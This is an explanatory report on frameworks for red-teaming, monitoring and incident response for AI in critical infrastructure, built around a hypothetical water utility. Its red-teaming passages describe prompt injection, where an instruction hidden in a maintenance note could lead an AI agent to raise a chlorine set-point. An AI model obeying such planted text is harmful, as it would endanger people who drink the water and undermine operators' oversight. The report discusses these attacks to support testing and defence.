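# Shared red-teaming, monitoring and incident-response frameworks for AI in critical infrastructure

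## AI in critical infrastructure and the practices to be shared

Critical infrastructure includes systems such as power grids, water plants, hospitals, banks and railways, whose failure would seriously harm public safety, health, security or the economy. The organisations that run these systems use artificial intelligence (AI) to predict when machines will break, flag faults and advise staff, and some plants run a small AI model inside the equipment controllers. Governments, regulators, AI developers and industry groups have tried to agree on common ways to test such AI, monitor it in service and respond when it fails. In *AI Incident Management*, a talk at a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026) quoted the reason given in the White House's AI Action Plan: AI is spreading, and planning now should limit the effects on critical services if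 it fails.

### What counts as critical infrastructure

Congress wrote the US definition of critical infrastructure in 2001. It covers systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that their loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), presidential directives divide these into sixteen sectors, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) coordinates work across them. The sectors are energy, water and wastewater, transportation, communications, healthcare, financial services, nuclear plants and materials, dams, emergency services, chemicals, commercial facilities, critical manufacturing, the defence industry, food and agriculture, government facilities, and information technology. An official report raised the possibility of adding space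 and the bioeconomy in 2022, but a 2024 presidential memorandum added no sectors (Congressional Research Service, 2024). *Scope Issues For Cos. To Consider Ahead Of Cyber Rules* (Brown, Brown and White, 2026) still counted sixteen in September 2026.

The European Union's 2024 AI Act has a much shorter list than the American one. Point 2 of Annex III, which lists high-risk uses, covers critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It applies only to AI intended as a safety component in the management or operation of that infrastructure. A model that schedules a water company's repair vans therefore falls outside point 2, although it counts as AI in critical infrastructure under the American definition. Point 2 also omits banks, hospitals, food and chemicals, though other parts of the Act cover some medical and lending systems on different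 grounds.

A site's sector is a poor guide to how critical the site is. When the US government first asked states and territories to nominate assets, its database grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos and water parks. San Francisco entered its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York listed subway stations individually. A later, stricter list held 1,404 assets in May 2021, with 88 in the top tier. Private firms own much of this infrastructure, so, as the Congressional Research Service points out, federal plans often depend on whether those firms are willing and able to take part. A practice meant for all US critical infrastructure therefore has to suit both a nuclear plant and a shopping centre, and it often needs their owners' consent.

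### Operational technology and the Purdue Model

Much of the difficulty in moving AI practices from offices to infrastructure comes from the difference between two kinds of equipment. Information technology (IT) stores and moves information, such as email, bills and patient records. Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical processes, such as the controllers that open valves or trip circuit breakers. Engineers commonly map the two with the Purdue Model, a set of levels numbered upwards from the machinery. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), issued that December by nine agencies from seven countries, lists examples of AI at each level.

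Level 0 holds the field devices, the sensors and actuators that measure and act on the physical process. In a water plant, these include chlorine analysers, flow meters and dosing pumps. Their main role in AI is to supply data that engineers use to train predictive models or detect unusual readings.

Level 1 consists of the local controllers, mainly programmable logic controllers, which are small rugged computers that read a sensor and drive a pump or valve. Some recent ones run a lightweight pretrained model that detects anomalies, balances loads or helps keep the equipment in a known safe state.

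Level 2 is the supervision of a single process or production line. Staff watch screens fed by a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, and predictive models search the same data for early signs of trouble so that staff can correct it.

Level 3 covers the whole site and includes the historian, a database of past readings. Models at this level predict when equipment will need maintenance, and some recommend actions to the control room.

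Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks, which are ordinary IT. The agencies place large language models here, along with AI agents, which take actions through tools or other software. Their uses include improving workflows between engineering and the business side. Other AI at these levels combines OT and IT data to detect threats or measure operational performance.

CISA and its partners generally place predictive models at Levels 0 to 3 and language models at Levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the OT network. The agencies call their examples "established and potential", so the list shows where AI could be used, not how much has been installed. Because language models can produce plausible falsehoods, the agencies conclude that these models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

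### An invented case: the water utility

A hypothetical water utility buys a model that recommends how much chlorine to add to the supply. Too little chlorine leaves germs alive in the pipes, and too much can harm the people who drink the water. The right dose shifts with temperature, flow and the state of the river. The model reads data from the historian at Level 3 and displays a dose, which a staff member accepts or rejects.

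The utility also runs an AI agent built on a large language model. The agent reads alarms and maintenance records and writes work orders for repair crews. It may also change set-points (the target values the controllers maintain) within limits the utility's engineers have fixed.

The utility is the *operator*, the organisation that runs the infrastructure and deploys the AI in it. A *vendor* sells the utility a product containing AI, and a *developer* trains the model in that product. One firm is both vendor and developer of the chlorine product. The agent came from a second vendor, which built it on a language model from a large AI company. The utility has no contract with that company.

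When the agent writes work orders, it operates at Level 4, where the nine agencies expect to find language models, but its control over set-points extends down to Levels 1 and 2. CISA and its partners advise operators to push data out of the OT network without giving AI systems standing access back into it, and to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. The agent is hard to reconcile with either recommendation. The utility might still want it because there may be only one person on shift at three in the morning.

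### Four practices, in an office and in a plant

**Red-teaming** is authorised testing in which people or programs try to make a system fail or misbehave, to find weaknesses before others do. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit firm that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, describes AI red-teaming as a "time-bound evaluation of risks". The time limit matters because the system keeps running and changing after the testers leave.

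Testers of an office chatbot can attack a copy, and often the live version too. At the utility, they might try prompt injection by hiding an instruction in a maintenance note to see whether the agent will raise the chlorine set-point. They cannot responsibly try that on a live drinking-water supply. CISA and its partners want AI testing to begin on infrastructure built for tests, then move to more realistic systems outside production, including hardware-in-the-loop systems, where real equipment runs against a simulated process. The AI should go into the working plant for further tests only after those stages. These earlier tests are only as good as the copy of the plant, and old plants are hard to copy. Many OT sites rely on older equipment without standard data formats or much computing power, and some of it is custom-built.

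**Runtime monitoring** means checking an AI system's inputs, outputs and actions while it is in service. Besides attacks, it has to catch problems such as *drift*, a loss of accuracy after deployment because conditions or data no longer match those the model learned from. At the utility, a change of water source or a new type of sensor could cause drift. The nine agencies advise operators to log inputs and outputs and to set thresholds for safe behaviour. They also want the AI to have its own identity in the logs, separate from those of staff and other machines, so that an investigator can tell who or what changed a setting.

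A monitor on an office system can hold back a doubtful answer for a few seconds while a second check runs. A control loop may not tolerate that delay, and how much delay a process can tolerate varies widely by sector. CISA and its partners warn that where AI influences control directly, a problem can escalate before staff know about it.

False alarms also cause harm. Suppose, for illustration, that the chlorine model makes a recommendation every fifteen minutes, or 96 a day, and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of the sound ones. That comes to about 350 false alarms a year. If the model goes wrong twice a year, staff will see about 175 false alarms for every true one, even if the monitor catches every fault. The agencies ask operators to compare false positives with the base rate of true ones, and they list distracted staff and needless shutdowns among the harms of a bad ratio.

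**Incident response** is the work of preparing for, detecting, containing, investigating, recovering from and reporting a failure or an attack. In an abstract that NIST (2026) published for its May workshop, Robert Saul, who manages incident response for customers at Amazon Web Services, summarised the traditional cycle in four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and work after the incident. He argued that each phase needs rethinking when the target is a model or an autonomous agent.

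Containing an incident is harder still when the AI system controls physical equipment. An office can disconnect an infected computer and let its user wait, but when a water utility disconnects its AI agent, the pumps still need a set-point and the town still needs water. CISA and its partners therefore tell operators to plan how they will bypass or replace a failed AI system, falling back to conventional automation or manual control. Manual control requires staff who can run the plant by hand, and the same agencies expect that skill to fade where staff rely on AI. Restoring a backup repairs the agent's records but does not correct badly dosed water already in the mains.

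**Governance** is the set of rules and responsibilities around a system: who approves it, who answers for it and who may switch it off. The IT department and the lawyers can settle most of this for an office tool, but in a plant the agencies want senior leadership, OT and IT engineers, the cybersecurity team and sometimes the vendors involved. Vendors increasingly build AI into OT devices, so an operator can acquire AI simply by replacing a controller. Some of these devices need an internet connection to work. The agencies recommend contracts that state what AI the product contains, require the vendor to notify the operator if it finds that the AI can give improper advice, and let the operator disable AI features. Industrial equipment lasts a long time, however, and a controller may well still be in use after the vendor stops supporting the model inside it.

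All four practices also have to fit with *functional safety*, the part of engineering that keeps equipment from injuring people or damaging property when something fails. Safety engineers define safe states, the conditions that equipment should reach after a fault. Switching off an overheating boiler makes it safe, but switching off a hospital ventilator can endanger the patient. CISA and its partners acknowledge that each sector has its own safety states and procedures, and that AI systems may not meet current safety standards, partly because their behaviour can be hard to predict. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile*, a NIST concept note (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), lists deterministic behaviour among the stringent requirements of infrastructure, meaning that the same input always gives the same output, but language models are usually designed with some randomness. If a red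 team's prompt fails to provoke the utility's agent once, the same prompt could therefore still succeed later.

### Why recent US documents say "super intelligence"

US federal documents from October 2026 refer to AI as "Super Intelligence" or "SI". President Trump signed the order requiring this, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), on 29 September. The full text appears in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*. As far as the law permits, agencies must use the new terms in their reports, websites, letters and policy documents, but they need not alter older regulations or contracts. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* quotes Trump's explanation that "it's not artificial. It's very powerful". The Hindustan Times attributed the change to the technology's unpopularity.

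The new term, "SI", implies no particular level of ability. AI researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human, but the order gives "SI" the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law. The nine agencies used the same definition in December 2025, and the utility's chlorine model is SI in this sense. The meaning could change, because the president's science adviser has until late November 2026 to propose a new statutory definition. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, expects the terminology to cause trouble for organisations' governance programmes, though existing legal definitions stand for now. Some agency bodies have new names too. The National Security Agency's Artificial Intelligence Security Center, which co-wrote the December guidance, is now the Super Intelligence Security Center, and ExecutiveGov gives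 the name of NIST's AI centre, formerly CAISI, as CAISSI.

### Who should write the common practice

Documents on these practices differ widely in force and can be sorted by status on a five-step scale. A framework is *proposed* while it is still being planned or drafted. It is *published as voluntary guidance* when it has been released but nobody has to follow it, and *in documented use* when there is evidence that operators apply it. It is *legally binding* when a law or a regulator requires it, and *enforced* once an authority has acted against someone for a breach. The December 2025 guidance is voluntary, according to its disclaimer. Sheh and Stanley's April 2026 note announced a *profile*, a version of a general framework adapted to one sector or use. The profile was only proposed at that point. A framework can skip steps. For example, a law may bind operators before there is any evidence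 that they follow it.

There are four views on where common practice should come from. Some people want one voluntary framework, such as NIST's planned profile, that every sector can adapt to its own equipment. Others would leave the task to each sector's regulators, who already know its machinery and its safe states. Supporters of binding law think too many operators and suppliers will skip costly testing, monitoring and reporting unless a statute such as the EU AI Act requires them to do it. A fourth group would start with the AI developers, because a fault in one widely sold model can appear in many sectors at once.

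## The case for one voluntary framework for all sectors

Supporters of a single framework point out that the sectors depend on each other. A water plant needs electricity for its pumps, and a power station may need water for cooling. AI has added to these ties. *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), describes how energy, transport and communications firms increasingly rely on AI, which in turn relies on data centres that need power, water and telecoms links. If an AI fault at the electricity company cuts the power, the water utility has an emergency even if its own AI is working well. The utility therefore has good reason to ask how the electricity company tests its AI, and the answer will be more useful if both describe tests and failures in the same way.

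Much of the AI also comes from the same few suppliers. Pendleton and colleagues describe investment concentrated in a handful of private companies. SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) summarises a study in which Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, warned that one attack on the AI stack could have cascading effects across industries. A flaw in one language model could affect a hospital's records and a railway's repair desk on the same day. A small utility has little power on its own to get better logs from a vendor, but if every sector asks for the same logs, the vendor has a commercial reason to provide them and can build them once.

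Both works describe the shared dependence that a common framework would have to address, but neither argues for voluntary guidance alone. Pendleton and colleagues direct their remedies to every branch of federal and state government as well as to business, and Americans for Responsible Innovation wants CISA to lead on the AI sector's cybersecurity.

AI developers and infrastructure operators also need shared definitions. An AI developer may use "safety" for a model's refusal to help build weapons, while a plant engineer uses it for equipment that does not injure people. CISA and its partners specify that "safety" on its own always means functional safety in their guidance. Without an agreed definition, a red team hired to check the safety of the utility's agent could spend its time testing for offensive answers and never try to change a chlorine set-point.

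The last argument for a voluntary framework is speed, because an agency can revise voluntary guidance without waiting for a legislature to vote. In November 2026, for instance, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI that focuses on agents, and gave the public until 18 December to comment. NIST hopes the taxonomy will establish a common language for later standards. Pendleton and colleagues give a reason to move quickly when they note that utilities have struggled with cyber threats since they began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s.

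### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

NIST is a non-regulatory agency in the US Department of Commerce, so it publishes standards and guidelines but does not enforce them. It released its *AI Risk Management Framework* (AI RMF) in January 2023. According to the framework, NIST wrote it after several public drafts and workshops and intends it for voluntary use. In its accompanying roadmap, NIST calls the framework "non-sector specific, and use-case agnostic".

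The framework has four functions. Under *govern*, an organisation decides who is accountable for its AI, what its policies are and how it will deal with suppliers. This function applies across the other three. Under *map*, the organisation sets out what a system is for, whom it could affect and how it could go wrong. Under *measure*, it tests for those risks and tracks them, with numbers where possible. Under *manage*, it ranks the risks, decides which to reduce and which to accept, and plans for response and recovery.

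At the water utility, governing would include naming the manager who may switch off the agent. Mapping would identify the chance that muddy river water causes errors in the chlorine model, and measuring would show how large those errors become. The utility would then manage the risk, perhaps by ignoring the model's output after heavy rain. NIST leaves each organisation to choose its own risk tolerance, including how much error is acceptable, so one framework can cover both a bank and a dam.

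NIST adapts the framework through profiles. In July 2024 it issued one for generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. The profile suggests actions for risks specific to that technology but still applies across sectors.

NIST is revising the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to a note above NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) still listed the task in March 2026. Those deletions alone should change little for a plant engineer. A deeper rewrite would matter more, because NIST plans to take the characteristics of trustworthy AI in its critical infrastructure profile from this framework.

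### The Department of Homeland Security's framework

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department, divided the work by organisation instead of by task in its *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*, published in November 2024. DHS developed the framework with its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, an advisory group that included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia as well as infrastructure executives, civil rights leaders, academics and elected officials.

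The framework sets out voluntary responsibilities for five groups: cloud and computing providers, AI developers, infrastructure owners and operators, civil society, and the public sector. It sorts risks into attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures of design or implementation. Using a language model to plan a break-in at the water utility is an attack that uses AI, while hiding an instruction in a maintenance note is an attack on an AI system. A design failure requires no attacker and could occur if, for example, the vendor trained the chlorine model only on summer data.

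DHS asked operators to maintain cybersecurity practices that account for AI, protect customers' data when adapting a model, and give the public meaningful information about how they use AI to provide services. It also asked them to monitor how AI systems perform and share the results with developers and researchers. Sharing these results supports the case for a common framework, because developers rarely see what their models do inside a plant, nor do operators often see the other plants where the same model runs.

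It is unclear whether DHS still endorses its framework. On his first day in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the board, and DHS ended the memberships of its advisory committees that same week. When CISA and its partners listed further resources for operators in December 2025, they included NIST's framework and a British code of practice but left out the DHS framework. The omission is weak evidence that DHS has dropped its support, but an operator would be wise to treat the DHS framework as guidance from a previous administration rather than current policy.

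### The nine-agency principles for operational technology

The guidance that nine agencies issued in December 2025 is narrower and deals much more directly with the machinery. BP, five technology and security firms, and some Australian infrastructure organisations contributed to it. CISA and its partners organised it under four principles.

The first principle is to understand AI. Operators should learn how AI can fail in a plant, agree with suppliers who is responsible for what, and train staff to check its output against other evidence, such as a vibration sensor or their own senses. The second principle is to consider whether AI belongs in the operational technology environment. Operators should ask whether an established technology would do the job. They should also protect their engineering data, because network diagrams and schematics stay useful to attackers for years. The third principle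 covers governance and assurance, and includes the advice on testing. The fourth covers oversight and failsafes, and the agencies introduce it by stating that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety.

Section 3.3 covers testing in only a few paragraphs. Besides staged progress from test infrastructure to the working plant, it allows low-fidelity tests early on, because engineers can repeat tests quickly on a rough imitation of the plant. Virtualised controllers, software copies of the devices that run pumps and valves, can also save time when physical effects do not need modelling. An operator may instead work with the vendor to understand the vendor's own tests and whether they depend on particular operating systems or protocols. Operators should "only move the AI system into production for additional testing after sufficient testing" elsewhere, but the agencies do not define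 "sufficient".

Section 4.1, on monitoring, begins with an inventory of every AI component and any component that relies on one. The operator should then "establish and maintain a known good state or thresholds for safe behavior", so that staff know when to do maintenance or restore a backup. If an AI system only gives advice, the plant can pass its recommendations through the existing change-approval procedure. If AI updates the control logic itself, the agencies suggest using safety thresholds or alternative sensors to create points where a person steps in.

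The section's worked example is a system that reads plant data and recommends when to take equipment out of service. A statistical check flags unusual predictions, and staff monitor the results on the screens they already use. The system keeps a time-stamped record of its inputs and outputs, and a red team tests it regularly. The agencies also want regular review meetings with vendors. They call it an open question whether tools that explain a model's reasoning are adequate for OT.

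Section 4.2 opens with the instruction to "establish failsafe mechanisms that enable AI systems to fail gracefully without disrupting critical operations". Adding AI to a plant inevitably creates new ways for the whole plant to fail, so the agencies want operators to account for these failures in both their functional safety procedures and incident response plans. The plans should cover attacks on the AI as well as accidental failures. NIST also intends to update its general incident-response guidelines, according to its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

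This document is the most usable of the group for a plant. It explains that it was needed because international technical standards for AI mostly assume an IT setting.

### The draft Cyber AI Profile

Two weeks after that guidance appeared, NIST published a draft for people who manage cybersecurity. The draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The older framework, now in version 2.0, has six functions (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover), which NIST divides into categories and subcategories of desired outcomes.

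The draft covers three areas for each outcome: securing an organisation's own AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. The first is most relevant to AI deployed inside infrastructure. Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile* describes tables that set out AI considerations for all three areas and give each subcategory a proposed priority from 1 to 3. An operator with a small security team could use these priorities to decide what to do first. *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (Betancourt, 2026) gives an example from the govern function, in which the relevant teams should understand which business outcomes rely on AI and be able to assess its decisions and respond to its errors.

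Many operators already use the older framework's categories, so they can add AI to an existing programme instead of starting a new one. D2P Magazine reported that more than 6,500 people had joined the community NIST set up to contribute to the draft. NIST took comments until 30 January 2026 and planned to use them in an initial public draft.

The profile would help the water utility with a stolen password or a poisoned maintenance note. It would help less if the chlorine model lost accuracy because the utility switched to another river, since that fault involves no attacker and is more a matter of process engineering than cybersecurity. The vocabulary is also not yet fully shared. The nine agencies took their definition of AI from federal law, whereas the profile, according to Mondaq, deliberately leaves AI undefined and counts any system with AI capabilities as an "AI system".

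### The planned profile for critical infrastructure

In April 2026, NIST announced a profile to address the gap between general frameworks and working plants. ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) lists energy, water and transportation among the profile's intended sectors, and NIST has invited all the others to take part.

In their concept note of 7 April, Sheh and Stanley promised to harmonise definitions across AI and infrastructure so that sectors can cooperate more easily. They also promised support for rigorous "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification", which checks whether a system works as specified and suits its purpose. The profile is to address graceful degradation (losing abilities in steps instead of all at once) and fail-safe operation (ending in a safe condition after a fault). It should take account of old equipment,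 scattered sites and limited resources.

Two of the note's examples show what this could mean in practice. In one, the owner of a plant monitoring system watches for conditions outside the range in which engineers have verified it. The utility might check, for instance, whether the river is warmer or muddier than in any of the chlorine model's tests. In the other, an optimisation system openly reduces its own role when conditions turn bad and alerts its human supervisors.

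The profile is also meant to help operators pass their requirements on to developers and others in the supply chain. Most operators will never train a model, so this could be its most valuable part. A water engineer knows that a dose must never jump suddenly, but may not know how to write that as a requirement a software company can test.

NIST appears not to have published a draft of the proposed profile by early December 2026. *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page that NIST last changed on 30 September 2026, still listed the project as a concept note. On the project's own page, *Concept Note*, NIST invited people from all sectors to join a mailing list and a planned discussion channel.

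Eight months without a draft is not unusual for NIST. The Cyber AI Profile took ten months from concept paper to preliminary draft, and at the same pace a draft of this one would appear around February 2027. Other profiles have taken longer. NIST (2026) released the second public draft of a cybersecurity profile for semiconductor factories in December 2026, 22 months after the first. An agency can issue voluntary guidance without legislation, but it still has to consult the people who will use it. The claim that voluntary guidance keeps pace with AI is therefore stronger for a taxonomy of attacks than for a profile that whole industries must agree on.

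### Applying the principles at the water utility

If the utility follows the nine-agency principles in good faith, it will have clear guidance on several matters, but its engineers will have to decide others.

| Matter | What the principles settle | What the utility must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the chlorine model | Test away from the live plant first | How many seasons, floods and sensor faults the tests should include |
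| Monitoring | Log inputs and outputs, and set bounds for safe behaviour | How wide the bounds are, and how many false alarms staff can bear |
| The agent's access | Limit its control of equipment without a human in the loop | Whether limits fixed in advance can stand in for a person at night |
| Red-teaming | Do it regularly | How often, by whom and with what methods |
| Fallback | Keep a way to run without AI, and a threshold for returning to it | The threshold, and how quickly staff must act |
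| The vendors | Ask for disclosure, warnings and a way to disable AI features | What to do if a vendor refuses |

The chlorine model does fairly well here. It only gives advice, much like the system that recommends maintenance in the agencies' example. The utility can keep running its old dosing calculation alongside the model, compare the results, and go back to the calculation if the model performs badly.

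The agent is a harder case. CISA and its partners advise strongly against letting language models make safety decisions, but they do not say whether changing a set-point counts as one. A cautious engineer would say it does, since the dose affects everyone who drinks the water. The vendor could reply that the utility's engineers made the safety decision when they fixed the limits, and that any value inside them is safe. That is true only if the limits are safe in all conditions, and a dose that is harmless on an ordinary day may be too weak after a storm has washed sewage into the river. The utility could take the principles seriously and reach either conclusion. Under the more careful reading, the agent would write work orders and propose set-points, and a person would approve each change.

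### Can anyone check principles without thresholds?

Critics object that nobody can check whether an operator has followed such guidance. Two utilities might use the same chlorine model, for example, but one returns to its old calculation when the model's dose differs from the calculated dose by 10%, and the other does so at 40%. If the calculated dose is 2 milligrams per litre, the first utility accepts model doses between 1.8 and 2.2, and the second accepts doses between 1.2 and 2.8. An auditor could confirm that both have set a threshold, as the agencies ask, but the guidance offers no basis for calling either threshold unsafe.

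The agencies' one set of performance figures does not help, because it consists of business and engineering targets for an invented plant. In a fictional assessment of AI for maintaining a generator, CISA and its partners look for 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% gain in the equipment's overall effectiveness, and they cap network bandwidth use at 80%. They give no figure for false alarms, but ask that such alarms be rare, provide context and remain actionable, so that staff do not tire of them.

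Supporters have a good answer to part of this. No single numerical requirement could suit every sector, because a delay that a water tank tolerates might trip a power line. A common framework should therefore set the questions, and more specific documents should turn the answers into requirements. NIST has begun to do this for security. Megas and colleagues mention a companion series that adapts SP 800-53, the agency's catalogue of security controls, to AI systems. An auditor can check a control, such as a requirement that the AI have its own login, more easily than a principle.

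Procurement can then make such controls compulsory. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* notes that contractors must already implement SP 800-53 under federal acquisition rules and FedRAMP, the programme that vets cloud services for US agencies. Another NIST publication, on supply-chain risk, applies to certain purchases. NIST wrote both as guidance, but buyers made them binding. A vendor that improves its product to win a federal contract may well sell the same version to water utilities.

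Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* (2026) suggests that the Cyber AI Profile could also become a de facto benchmark for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs. A longer version of the alert, Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, tells companies to treat the draft as an early sign of how others may judge "reasonable" practice. Betancourt adds that customers, investors and regulators already tend to think better of organisations that align with NIST's resources. These are lawyers' forecasts and impressions, and lawsuits generally come after the harm.

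Earlier NIST publications show that voluntary guidance can become mandatory, but these precedents are mostly about information security. They give less reason to expect the same for functional safety, where the missing thresholds matter most. Federal purchasing rules also bind those who sell to the government, and a town's water utility is neither a federal agency nor, usually, a federal contractor. The utility would have to write its own contract terms, which would cover only the vendors it deals with directly and not the large AI company behind its agent.

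Profiles do not always become stricter as they develop, either. When NIST revised the semiconductor profile in response to comments, it removed the tables on criticality and made clearer that the profile was voluntary and non-regulatory. The planned infrastructure profile could become stricter, since Sheh and Stanley promise "practical, actionable, and measurable steps". But to settle the dispute between the two utilities, it would have to give a figure for chlorine dosing or name someone competent to set one, and a document for every sector is unlikely to do either.

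## The case for leaving each sector to its own regulator

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) already sets limits for chlorine in drinking water. The yearly average can't exceed 4 milligrams per litre, and a utility that draws from a river must keep at least 0.2 milligrams per litre in the water entering its pipes. Those limits would not settle the dispute between the two utilities, because ranges of 1.2 to 2.8 and 1.8 to 2.2 both fit inside them. But the EPA and the state officials who enforce its rules know how chlorine behaves, and they could set a narrower range for doses that a model recommends. People who favour sector regulation want each industry's regulator to set limits of this kind for that industry's machinery.

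Supporters of leaving each sector to its own regulator argue mainly that the hazards differ. A bank can release a payment that its fraud model wrongly blocked, but a pilot may have seconds to recover from a bad instruction. Tolerable failure rates also differ, so a limit that suits the grid would be far too loose for an aircraft. US grid planners commonly accept a supply shortage on about one day in ten years, while airliner designers have to show that a catastrophic failure of a system should be expected less than about once in a billion flight hours.

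Unlike NIST, sector regulators can also make operators comply. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations inspectors at every operating nuclear plant, airliners cannot carry passengers until a regulator certifies the design, and bank examiners read confidential internal records. These regulators have years of accident reports, and in aviation near-miss reports too, so they know how equipment and staff in their sectors tend to fail. A new AI regulator would have to build that knowledge from scratch.

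### Electricity

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit, writes reliability standards for the US grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) can approve them and make them mandatory. Congress set up this arrangement in 2005, two years after a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the US and Canada.

FERC has used this power in response to AI, but only to AI's demand for electricity. On 16 July 2026 it directed NERC to file mandatory standards for data centres and other "computational loads", as Patel (2026) reported in *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*. NERC and PJM, which runs the largest US regional grid, each submitted a proposal in November. In *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, Patel (2026) linked the filings to concerns about large-load transfers, in which a data centre switches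 to its own backup supply and the grid has to rebalance after the sudden drop in demand.

Four months from order to proposal is fast compared with NIST's pace on profiles. But the proposals concern data centres as customers of the grid and do not apply to a model that advises the people who run the grid.

Grid operators are already interested in such models. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the organisation that runs most of the Texas grid, describes machine learning that improves forecasts and gives control-room staff real-time recommendations. NERC has studied these uses without regulating them. The American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities, summarised a NERC white paper that discussed AI in real-time operations in the context of the grid's growing complexity. NERC's *Comments of the North American Electric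 Reliability Corporation*, sent to the Department of Energy after an executive order of October 2023, focus on how AI could improve reliability.

As of early December 2026, neither FERC nor NERC appears to have proposed a standard for AI in grid operations. A utility can therefore put a forecasting model in its control room without AI-specific evidence, and NERC does not require it to monitor the model for drift. NERC's general standards still require utilities to control changes to the computer systems that matter most to the grid, and to staff the main control rooms with certified operators, whatever software those operators use.

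Industry has started to fill the gap. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit research body, launched SAFERai.power with more than 25 founding members, including NERC, PJM, large utilities, Microsoft and Nvidia. According to T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities*, the initiative will produce a risk framework, an open-source assessment toolkit and templates for technology suppliers and utilities to document an AI system's risks. The framework is meant to sort uses into tiers and set out failure modes, levels of autonomy and guardrails. NERC's membership gives the project some standing, but utilities can ignore the result unless NERC later turns part of it into a standard.

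### Nuclear power

In September 2024 the NRC, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) and Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) published a joint paper on AI. It seems to be their latest, since the NRC still presented it in 2026 as the product of the three countries' collaboration.

The regulators' approach depends on the consequences if an AI system fails and how much it does without a person. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK regulators issue nuclear AI guidelines* lists both among the topics of the 27-page paper, along with human and organisational factors, fitting AI into existing nuclear systems, and managing it from design to deployment. A model that moved control rods by itself would rank much higher on both than one that sorted old maintenance records, so a regulator would want far more evidence before allowing it.

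Slides from a December 2024 briefing at the World Institute for Nuclear Security, WINS (2024), list existing safety and security engineering principles first among the considerations for developers. This ordering fits the case for sector regulators, because nuclear engineers already know how to build a safe system around a part they do not fully trust, by adding separate protection that works if the part fails.

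However, CNSC, ONR and NRC (2024) do not specify what evidence a plant needs. They state that their paper is neither requirements nor guidance, and that any future rules would go through each agency's normal process. Until then, AI falls under ordinary licensing. In the US, a plant may change its equipment or procedures without NRC approval only if the change passes a list of tests in federal regulations, one of which is that it causes no more than a minimal increase in accident frequency. Retraining a model that affects safety equipment would presumably have to pass the same tests, though regulators wrote them for pumps and conventional software.

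### Aviation

Aviation regulators review safety evidence before an aircraft carries passengers, but they have not yet settled what evidence to accept for AI. When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) released its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in July 2024, it said the industry lacks a method for assuring the safety of AI, according to Unmanned Airspace's *FAA's initial roadmap for AI safety assurance*. The roadmap still appears to be at Version I.

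The FAA's seven guiding principles for AI all favour gradual introduction, with an emphasis on treating AI as a tool and not as a human, according to The Air Current, an aviation news service. One principle separates "learned" AI, which engineers freeze before it enters service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing while it operates. The FAA also planned a policy statement for late 2024 that would tell applicants to disclose any use of AI and discuss a route to certification early, Urban Air Mobility News reported. The agency expected to take a direct part in AI projects because they are so unusual. It would work out the evidence with each applicant case by case, which is thorough but slow.

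How to certify safety-critical AI in aircraft with confidence remains an open technical problem. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a 2021–2024 project, describes this uncertainty and evaluates current verification methods for uses such as autonomous flight control and collision avoidance.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has got further with drafting. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness, which it expects to maintain the current level of safety. They cover two of its levels of AI, Level 1 (the AI assists a person) and Level 2 (a person and the AI work as a team). Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) lists AI assurance, human factors and ethics as the main subjects. It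 also reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, which would write this generic framework into the rules for each branch of aviation.

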